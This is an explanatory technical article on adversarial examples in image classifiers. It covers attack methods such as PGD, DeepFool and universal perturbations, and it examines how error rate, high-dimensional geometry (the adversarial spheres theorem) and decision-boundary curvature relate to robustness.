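# Adversarial Examples, Classification Accuracy and the Geometry of the Input Manifold

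## What are adversarial examples, and how could they be linked to accuracy?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. The most studied cases are photographs. An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that almost invisible changes to a picture could make a classifier assign it to nearly any class. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches.

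Adversarial examples are odd because they fool classifiers that are otherwise very accurate. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. It labelled 94.78% of the test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker could shift every colour value by up to about 3% of its range. Every image it labelled correctly was therefore very close to one it got wrong, although an error rate of about one in twenty might suggest that mistakes are confined to unusual images, such as blurred or badly cropped photographs. A decade of work on defences has narrowed the gap without closing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, the most robust of which scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28%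 under attack. The best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

### Pictures as points

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the input space, and a perturbation moves it a short distance to another point. The classifier computes one score per class at every point and outputs the class with the highest score, which divides the input space into ten regions, one for each class. The surfaces between the regions, where the two top scores tie, form the decision boundary. An attack succeeds when the perturbation moves the image across this boundary into the region of a wrong class.

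A classifier's error set, E, is the set of all inputs it labels wrongly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, measure E in two ways. The error rate, μ(E), is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution (whatever process supplies the real images) falls in E. The other measure, d(E), is the average distance from such an input to the closest point of E. The puzzle is that μ(E) and d(E) are both small, so the classifier rarely makes mistakes, yet a typical input is close to one it would misclassify.

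Researchers use two measures of how close an adversarial example is to the original input. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. The usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values by that much. The L2 length of such a perturbation is then at most 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7. For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues give an expected squared distance of 512 between two random points in the input space, which puts them about 22.6 apart.

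Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under every perturbation up to the stated size. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks (the standard set, AutoAttack, combines four) and count the images still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors.

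The size limit is an imperfect way to ensure that the true label stays the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that about one in ten attacked images no longer fits its original label at the standard 8/255 limit. A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore not a sensible target on this benchmark, but such images are far too few to explain a robust accuracy of 0%.

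Almost every point in the input space is an image of coloured static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. They are usually assumed to lie on or near a data manifold, a curved set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the manifold's dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, the estimates range from 13 to 26, depending on how many neighbours are counted. The codimension, the number of dimensions left over, is then between 3,046 and 3,059. Loosely, a photograph can change in some twenty directions and remain a photograph, while changes in more than three thousand other directions turn it into something else. The method relies on assumptions about how evenly images are spread, which nobody can verify for real pictures,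 but it gave about the right answer on artificial images generated with a chosen number of free controls. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses the term "on-manifold adversarial example" for the result of an attack that stays on the manifold, which is itself a possible sample of the data.

### How attacks and adversarial training work

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the right label. Most attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the common benchmark. PGD starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the image and computes the gradient, which gives how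 fast the loss rises as each of the image's 3,072 values rises. It then moves every value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. The paper's hardest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. To check whether the search gets stuck, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the search misses little.

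PGD fixes the size of the perturbation in advance. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label at all. Suppose there are only two classes and the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary where f(x) = 0. The shortest way across is then perpendicular to the boundary, and the formula for it is exact:

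r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

A real network's boundary curves, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the approximate boundary, and repeats this from the new point until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to land on the far side of the boundary. With ten classes, it computes the step towards each of the nine other classes and takes the shortest. On a CIFAR-10 network with an 11.5% test error, the average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's length. On GoogLeNet, a network for the much larger photographs in the ImageNet collection, the figure was 0.19%. DeepFool can miss the true minimum, so its measured distances are, if anything, too long.

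Adversarial training runs the attack during training. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a min-max problem, choosing the weights that minimise the loss when each image is given the allowed perturbation that raises its loss most. For each batch, PGD is run against the current network, and the weights are updated on the perturbed images with their original labels. The perturbations must be recomputed each time because the ones that fool the network change as its weights do. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training, which uses only unmodified images. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. The method is also slow. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for each training step at nine times the usual amount with the now common 10-step attack.

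### Pockets, then straight lines

Szegedy and colleagues gave the first explanation of adversarial examples, describing them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit but a directed search finds easily. They compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where ink is 1 and paper is 0, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations of about 0.06, designed for the specific network, reduced accuracy to 0%.

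But these adversarial examples also fooled a network they were not made for. In the same experiments, perturbations of average size 0.065 made for one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in a second network with a different number of units. The second network made no errors under random noise of size 0.1. If each network had its own scattered pockets of adversarial examples, there would be no reason for the pockets to coincide.

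A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. A linear score multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values changes by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where the weight is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a change of 8/255 per value, each value contributes only about 0.0003, but the total is about 0.96, which could easily decide between two classes. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. The linear account therefore explains what the pockets were meant to explain, why adversarial changes affect the score so much more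 than random noise does. It also explains why the same adversarial examples fool different networks, provided that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights.

It also yielded the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little compute because it takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. On a simple linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the attack direction, a deeper network kept misclassifying it over long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

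Later measurements cast doubt on the linear account as a description of deep networks. Many of these networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space is divided into cells and the score is exactly linear within each one. Read strictly, the linear explanation implies that an image and its adversarial version share a cell. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a line in the attack direction tends to cross more cells than a line in a random direction. Many small coordinated changes can still add up in a function that bends, but the claim that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples looks much weaker. By 2018, Stutz and colleagues write, the idea that adversarial examples leave the data manifold had displaced both accounts.

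### Three things "linked" can mean

The pocket and linearity explanations both attribute adversarial examples to a defect in the model. Neither defect has much to do with accuracy, and a network could in principle lose either one and remain as accurate. In 2018 several groups argued that accuracy and vulnerability are linked, but they meant different things by this.

One claim is that if a classifier has an appreciable error rate, however the classifier is built, most inputs must lie close to one it gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for a synthetic dataset of two concentric spheres. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the directions in input space along which a network is easiest to fool are the ones it uses to tell the classes apart. Another claim is that a classifier has to give up some accuracy on unaltered inputs to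 become robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for an artificial dataset of their own in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

People conflate these three claims, but they should be kept separate because two of them imply opposite relationships between clean accuracy and robustness. Under the error-rate claim, the upper limit on robustness rises with accuracy, because the fewer errors a classifier makes, the further away the nearest one can be. On this view, anyone who wants robustness should work on accuracy. Under the trade-off claim, the limit falls as accuracy rises, at least near perfect accuracy, so gaining the last few points of accuracy means losing robustness. The shared-directions claim is about the inside of a single trained network. It implies that reducing the network's response along the vulnerable directions will lower its accuracy, which resembles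 the trade-off claim but leaves open whether a network trained differently could rely on other directions.

Three of the networks above can be cited as evidence for either side. The undefended one scored 94.78% clean and 0% robust, the adversarially trained one of 2017 scored 87.3% and 45.8%, and the most robust one in Bunzel's survey scored 93.6% and 75.28%, though the attacks differed somewhat. Accuracy fell as robustness rose between the first and second networks, which differ in training objective. Both rose between the second and third, which are both adversarially trained but separated by years of better recipes and larger networks. Stutz and colleagues instead varied the number of training images, with the network and method held fixed, and found that the extra accuracy did not make the network less robust. The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy can even reverse within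 one experiment. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they had many.

We can therefore conclude little from a correlation between accuracy and robustness across models unless we know how the models differed. The upper bounds also don't determine how models below them behave. A classifier far below both bounds can become more robust while its accuracy stays the same, and this wouldn't contradict either theorem.

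## Does a very small error rate put a mistake close to every input?

Photographs are poorly suited to testing whether a small error rate makes adversarial examples unavoidable, because nobody can write down the distribution they come from or check the true label of every altered picture. Gilmer and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which they knew both exactly. It consists of two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, in a space of n dimensions (500 in most of their experiments). Half the inputs are drawn uniformly from the surface of each sphere, and the classifier has to work out which sphere a point is on. The paper first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, and later authors often use that name for the dataset.

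A classifier can get every input right by taking the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, which gives the point's distance from the centre, and comparing it with 1.15. The data are also much simpler than images. The data manifold consists of the two surfaces and has codimension 1, compared with more than 3,000 for CIFAR-10. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 1.3 was fairly arbitrary, and they did not study how the gap between the spheres affects the results.

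### Errors that 20 million test points did not reveal

Their main network had two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden ReLU units. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise.) They trained the network on a stream of 50 million random points. It then correctly classified all 20 million new test points, 10 million from each sphere.

They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that stays on the sphere. After each step to increase the loss, the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. That distance alone determines the true label, so the label cannot change, and the new point is exactly as probable under the data distribution as the starting point. Any error the attack finds is therefore an on-manifold adversarial example, without the doubt about the true label that can arise with altered photographs.

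The search found errors on the same sphere as the random starting point, with the nearest at an average distance of 0.18. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. A typical input is therefore much closer to an error than to any other input one could expect to sample. Errors are even closer if the perturbation may leave the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues started on the inner sphere, searched the gap between the two spheres, and found points at an average distance of 0.08 that the network assigned to the outer sphere. These points lay about 1.07 from the centre, roughly halfway between the inner sphere and the ideal boundary at 1.15.

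Two-dimensional slices through the input space help explain why testing missed the errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's decision boundary is close to the ideal circle. In a slice that contains an adversarial direction, the boundary bulges so far outwards that the network confidently places some points in the inner sphere's class even though they are more than 2 from the centre. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassifies every point on the circle where the slice cuts the outer sphere. But random test points practically never fall near such a slice, because it takes up a vanishing share of the 500-dimensional space.

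The number of dimensions matters a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer dimensions and found no errors below 100, either near the starting point or far from it. An early version of the paper put the threshold at around 60. In two dimensions, a network trained on just 100 points made no visible errors on either circle.

### Why the distance has a ceiling

The theorem applies to any classifier whatever, trained or not. Let E be the points of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose that they make up less than half of it. Then the average distance to the closest error, d(E), is at most of the order of

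Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Nothing about the classifier enters except its error rate. The outer sphere does not enter either, so the ceiling would be the same with a gap of 3 as with a gap of 0.3.

The first step is to find which error set E of a given size is farthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere. For any distance r, consider the share of the sphere that lies more than r from E. Adding up these shares over all r gives d(E), so d(E) is largest for the set whose surroundings grow most slowly as r increases. An isoperimetric inequality, which Gilmer and colleagues take from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman, shows that this set is a cap, meaning all the points within some distance of a pole. Scattered patches of error with the same total area have more edge, so more of the sphere lies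 close to them. The upper bound on d(E) for caps therefore holds for every error set of the same size.

To measure a cap in high dimensions, we can let the first coordinate axis run through its pole, so that the cap consists of all points whose first coordinate x₁ exceeds some height. The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n. The typical size of x₁ is therefore 1/√n, which is about 0.045 for n = 500, and its distribution is very close to normal. Almost the whole sphere lies within a narrow band around the equator, whichever point is the pole. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to concentrate near any set of non-negligible probability.

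If the boundary of the cap is at height x₁ = α/√n, a random point falls in the cap with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds α, so an error rate of μ requires α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). A point outside the cap reaches it when its first coordinate increases by α/√n − x₁. Near the equator the surface runs almost parallel to the axis, so the distance along the surface is nearly equal to this increase. Since x₁ averages zero, the average distance is about α/√n, which is the formula above.

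The published proof sketch has an extra factor of √2 in this distance, which looks like a slip. The straight line from the equator to a height of 0.104 is 0.104 long to three decimals. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot has no √2 and closely matches averages they computed from a million sampled points. The sketch also has Φ⁻¹(μ) where it needs Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for small error rates.

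For n = 500, √n is 22.4. An error rate of 1% gives α = 2.33, so for any classifier with that error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. A cap covering 1% of this sphere extends from the pole to within six degrees of the equator. On an ordinary globe, a cap extending that far would cover 45% of the surface, and a cap covering 1% would end less than twelve degrees from the pole.

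| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error, n = 500 | Expected errors among 10 million test points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Under this limit, greater robustness requires a much lower error rate. To double the distance allowed at a 1% error rate, a classifier needs an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, and to triple it, about 1.5 in a trillion. The error rate has to fall roughly as exp(−n d²/2), where n is the dimension and d is the distance, so each equal increase in distance requires a larger proportional cut in the error rate than the one before. Higher dimension also lowers the ceiling on the distance. At a 1% error rate, it drops from 0.10 in 500 dimensions to 0.01 in 50,000.

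A low error rate makes robustness possible but does not guarantee it, because a classifier's few errors could still lie scattered across the whole sphere, leaving every input close to one.

### Sixty networks against the ceiling

How close real networks come to the ceiling therefore has to be measured. Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 trained models with it, using three architectures and training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. One architecture was the ReLU network above, and another was a much larger ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million weights. The team estimated each error rate from 100,000 random points, and each distance by running the on-sphere attack for up to 1,000 small steps from each of 100 random points.

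The models came close to the theorem's upper limit, as if each model's errors formed something like a cap. This is surprising, because training doesn't require it and 29 million weights could produce a far more ragged error set. A few models even appeared to do slightly better than the theorem allows. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimates and to the attack, which can miss the closest error and so overestimate the distance to it. The same bias would make every model look a little closer to the limit than it is.

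The comparison covers only models that make enough errors to count. A test of 100,000 points can't reliably detect an error rate much below 1 in 100,000, so the graph leaves out the most accurate networks. One of these made no errors in 20 million tests, and its published figures allow a rough check. Ten million correct answers on the inner sphere imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 3 in 10 million. At that rate the ceiling on the distance is 0.22, and a lower error rate would raise it, but the measured distance was 0.18. If the errors formed a cap at a distance of 0.18, the network would have misclassified nearly 300 of those ten million points. This network's errors are therefore closer than its accuracy requires, and the theorem explains much but not all of its vulnerability.

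### A network with a formula for its errors

Gilmer and colleagues could analyse the third architecture completely. Their "quadratic network" has a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the coordinates. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by one number and adds another. With 500 inputs, it has 500,002 adjustable numbers, although the problem needs only a single threshold.

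After a suitable rotation of the axes, which changes nothing on a sphere, the network's decision boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's depend on the weights. (These α's have nothing to do with the height of a cap.) This is an ellipsoid, the high-dimensional version of a squashed ball, and the network assigns points inside it to the inner sphere. To classify perfectly, the ellipsoid has to fit between the two spheres. Consider the point of the inner sphere that lies exactly on axis i, with zᵢ = 1 and every other coordinate zero. The left-hand side is then αᵢ, so if αᵢ exceeds 1 the network places this point outside the ellipsoid and gets it wrong. The point of the outer sphere on the same axis gives 1.69αᵢ, which is too small if αᵢ is below 1/1.69, or about 0.592. The network is perfect if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between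 0.592 and 1.

Squaring a number removes its sign, so this network always gives opposite points the same label, and its errors come in opposite pairs. The errors therefore can't form a single cap. Two opposite caps that together cover 1% of the sphere are about 0.08 from a random point on average, compared with 0.10 for one cap of the same total size.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on an endless stream of new points, all 500 coefficients were in the right range and there were no adversarial examples. When they trained it repeatedly on a fixed set of one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. Their final text reports 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while the caption to the histogram of the coefficients gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹, presumably from a different run. The theorem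 allows an average distance of up to 0.30 for an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ and up to about 0.4 for 10⁻²⁰.

The estimated rates come from a short calculation. A random point on the unit sphere can be produced by drawing n independent standard normal numbers uᵢ and dividing them all by the length of the resulting vector. The condition for an error on the inner sphere, Σαᵢzᵢ² > 1, then becomes Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0. This sum has many independent terms, so it is roughly normal, and

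error rate ≈ Φ(m/s), with m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)²

For an accurate network, m is negative and much larger in size than s. (The paper's main text omits the square on s and reverses a sign, but its appendix has the version given here.) Gilmer and colleagues found that the formula tracks the measured error rate well when there are enough errors to count. At rates like 10⁻²⁰, the formula relies on the extreme tail of the normal approximation, and they are unsure how accurate the approximation is there. Such rates are therefore best read as "far too small to measure".

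A network can be almost always right even if every coefficient is wrong. Suppose, for example, that 250 of the coefficients are 0.55 and the other 250 are 1.05, all outside the permitted range. The classifier then makes an error only if a point has less than 10% or more than about 92% of its squared length in the first 250 coordinates. A random point has 50% there, give or take 3 percentage points, so it would have to be more than twelve standard deviations from the mean to cause an error. On practically every input, the coefficients that are too small compensate for those that are too large, and only someone who chooses a point deliberately can find an error.

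The example also suggests caution about counting wrong coefficients. Wrong coefficients prove that errors exist, but the distance to those errors depends on how wrong the coefficients are. Here, the nearest error to a typical point of the inner sphere is about 0.46 away, further than the gap between the spheres.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a quadratic network that was too small for its task, with 1,000 hidden units for spheres in 2,000 dimensions. With so few units, at least 1,000 of the 2,000 coefficients must be zero, so the network does not use at least half the directions. Its estimated error rates were nevertheless 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer. A network must be far bigger to make no errors than to make almost none, and ordinary testing cannot reveal the difference.

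Training can even move a network away from a perfect solution. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all its coefficients in the right range. It already gave the correct sphere a probability of more than 99.8% on every input, but its loss could still fall, because the loss decreases as confidence rises. As they continued training on the fixed dataset, the average loss on test points kept falling while the loss on the worst points rose steeply, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. This could happen because training reduces the average loss, and errors that random points never hit have hardly any effect on an average over random points.

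### Classifiers with no errors at all

The ceiling rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero, and the theorem gives no ceiling when the error rate is zero. The classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors on the spheres. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) note in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that it also withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.15 in any direction, which is the best that any classifier can do with spheres 0.3 apart. So the theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable on this dataset. Explaining why a classifier is vulnerable here means explaining why it makes any errors, and the quadratic network with unlimited data shows that ordinary training can sometimes remove every error.

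Other researchers have built robust classifiers for the spheres without fixing the threshold by hand. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, use the distances between training points. In high dimensions these distances are almost constant: about 1.41 between two points on the inner sphere, 1.84 between two on the outer sphere, and 1.64 between points on different spheres. They link any two points less than about 1.49 apart, so the inner points form one tightly linked group and the outer points have no links. To classify a new point, they add it to this network and compute features from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network, which give linked points similar values. The new point joins the group if it comes from the inner sphere and otherwise stays isolated.

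Moving the new point by up to 0.0375 almost never changes its links, so its features and label stay the same. Garg and colleagues prove that this works for all but a tiny fraction of both spheres, even with a modest training set. By contrast, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point fails badly here, because the nearest neighbours of an outer point are usually on the inner sphere, 1.64 away, rather than on its own sphere, 1.84 away.

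This result is consistent with the ceiling, even though the method has a non-zero error rate and resists perturbations of a fixed size in any number of dimensions. Its error rate shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, so Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) grows in proportion to √n and cancels the √n in the denominator. The ceiling falls with dimension only for classifiers whose error rate does not shrink this fast.

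Głuch and Urbanke give a more general construction that starts from any accurate classifier. They cut the space at random into small cells and give each cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in it. This removes isolated errors, and a point well inside a cell can move a little without changing its label. On the spheres, the perturbation size for which they can guarantee robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They describe this as competitive with the best possible result for classifiers no more accurate than the original, but their estimate of that best result assumes that a cap's share of the sphere grows by a factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ when the cap expands by ε. For a cap covering 0.5% of a 500-dimensional sphere and an expansion of 0.01, that factor would be about 145, whereas the normal approximation gives 1.9. At fixed error rates, then, the geometry permits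 robustness that shrinks only as 1/√n, which is far better than they guarantee.

Another approach is to build the problem's symmetry into the model. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) considers an idealised Bayesian network that outputs its uncertainty and gives the same answer however the spheres are rotated. One labelled point on a sphere is then enough to determine the label of the whole sphere, and the network's uncertainty rises for points off both spheres. The argument is sound for the ideal case, but it assumes much of what has to be achieved, because a network unaffected by rotation has only the distance from the centre left to learn. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) also applies Bayesian methods to the dataset, on the suspicion that local overfitting causes the errors, and usefully distinguishes detecting an error from fixing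 it.

In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) partly explain why ordinary ReLU networks are poor at measuring distance from the centre. Nagarajan and Kolter had moved each training point straight in or out to the other sphere and found that a trained network misclassified all the resulting points. Bachmann and colleagues explain this for infinitely wide ReLU networks, whose training they can describe exactly. If such a network has no bias terms (constants that it adds to its weighted sums), multiplying an input by 1.3 multiplies the score by 1.3. The sign of the score, which decides the label, stays the same. The network therefore classifies a point only by its direction from the centre, although the correct label depends only on its distance.

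The remedy in their title is a large enough bias in the output layer, which lets the score change sign between the spheres. The effect also disappears without this bias if there is enough training data. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from a mismatch between this dataset and this architecture, and they question whether it is relevant to more realistic data, where direction carries information about the class. Their finding does not by itself explain the distance of 0.18, because isolated errors directly above or below the training points would be as far from a fresh input as the training points are, which is more than 1. But it does show that the difficulty on the spheres is partly due to the choice of network, which a theorem about all classifiers cannot show.

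The theorem suggests that more accurate networks should still be harder to attack. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) applies the same isoperimetric inequality to the quadratic network and argues that higher accuracy improves the robustness guarantee when robustness is measured by the number of queries an attacker needs.

### The same test on handwritten digits

Isoperimetric results exist for other distributions too, but no one has a formula for the distribution of real images, so Gilmer and colleagues instead tried to find out how strong a similar theorem could be for the handwritten digits of MNIST. If someone can construct a set that contains 1% of the digits and is far from most of the others, no theorem can rule out such a set.

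They searched among half-spaces (all the points on one side of a flat surface) because the best error sets on the sphere also come from half-spaces. They chose the direction in which the digits vary most and placed the surface so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. On the test images, this set had μ = 0.01 and d = 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network they trained had μ = 0.007 and d = 1.3. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 6.59 is equivalent to changing about 43 pixels from white to black, and a distance of 1.3 to changing fewer than two.

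Gilmer and colleagues concede that this leaves room to improve robustness without giving up accuracy. For a 1% error rate on MNIST, a theorem that covers every possible error set could not put the upper limit on distance below 6.59, so it could not explain why the network's errors are only 1.3 away. They also cite a defended network from other researchers with an error rate of μ = 0.014 and an estimated distance of d = 5.0. The true distance is probably somewhat smaller, but outside attempts to refute that network's robustness had failed at the time. It made twice as many errors as the ordinary network, but they were nearly four times as far away, and the error rate alone cannot explain that difference.

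A stronger theorem might still hold for the error sets of trained networks. Gilmer and colleagues suggest looking for one, since they constructed their half-space rather than obtaining it by training. The distance of 6.59 is also large enough that a change of that size may well turn one digit into another. On the evidence so far, the theorem is much weaker for digits than for spheres. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the result as a warning about geometry and judges that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

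The two datasets differ in shape. A sphere looks the same from every side, so all half-spaces that contain 1% of it are equally far from a typical point. Most of the variation among MNIST digits is in about 100 of the 784 directions, so the distance to a half-space depends heavily on which way it faces. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a second half-space that faces a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It contained 0.01% of the data, a hundredth as much as the first, but was almost 80 times closer, at an average distance of 0.084. For data of this shape, the distance to the nearest error can depend far more on the direction in which the errors lie than on how many there are.

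## Do networks classify with the same image directions that attacks use?

A trained network's errors lie in similar directions from one photograph to the next. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found single patterns, which they called universal perturbations, that change a network's label for most images but are faint enough for people to overlook. Jetley, Lord and Torr drew on these patterns, and on later measurements of how decision boundaries curve, to claim that networks classify with the same image directions that attacks use.

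### One pattern for most photographs

To build a universal perturbation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with a blank pattern and worked through 10,000 training images. If adding the current pattern didn't change an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the shortest step from there across the decision boundary, and added that step to the pattern. If the pattern exceeded a size limit, they shrank it to fit. They went through the images several times, until the pattern changed enough labels.

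The patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network, when tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs not used to build them. No colour value changed by more than 10 of the 255 brightness steps. A pattern built for GoogLeNet from 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fooled the network on more than 30% of new images. Patterns also worked on networks they were not built for. The one for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels in each of five other networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that universal perturbations generally transfer between models better than perturbations made for a single image.

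On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, a universal perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical photograph, changed about 85% of the labels, while random noise of the same length changed 10%. Random noise needs a length of roughly 20,000 to change most labels. A universal perturbation would have to be about that long too if the direction the decision boundary faces near one image were unrelated to the direction it faces near others.

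The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these perturbations for many images and found that most lay close to a subspace (all the combinations of a chosen set of directions) with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A random pattern of length 2,000 from the 100 leading directions changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for random patterns from the whole input space and 85% for the pattern their algorithm found. They attributed the gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm, which searches for the best direction instead of taking a random one. A year later, they gave a fuller explanation based on how the boundary curves.

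### Where the boundary bends

A flat plane that contains an image, the closest point on the decision boundary and some sideways direction cuts the boundary along a curve. The boundary's curvature in that direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at the closest point, or zero if the curve is a straight line. The curvature is positive if the boundary bends around the image and negative if it bends away.

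Positive curvature lets an image cross the decision boundary by moving sideways. Suppose the boundary is 1 unit away at its closest point and bends around the image in a circle of radius 5. If the image moves at right angles to the direction of that point, it crosses the boundary after 3 units. It would never cross a flat boundary by moving this way.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 images for two small CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few, more often negatively than positively. The team extracted the most common curved directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary near new images was also strongly curved along them.

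They then measured how much of a perturbation's length lies in the subspace spanned by the 200 leading shared directions. For random noise the share was 0.25, as expected for 200 of 3,072 dimensions (√(200/3,072) ≈ 0.25). For adversarial perturbations it was 0.60 on one network and 0.64 on the other. For the difference between two photographs it was only about 0.10, or 1% of the squared length. Photographs therefore differ mostly in directions to which the network responds weakly. They differ little in the sensitive directions, which may help explain why a small perturbation there is enough to change the classification.

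In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that shared directions of positive curvature guarantee small universal perturbations. Suppose that every image is 1 unit from the boundary and that the boundary has curvature of at least κ along most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, there is then a universal perturbation of length about

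1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

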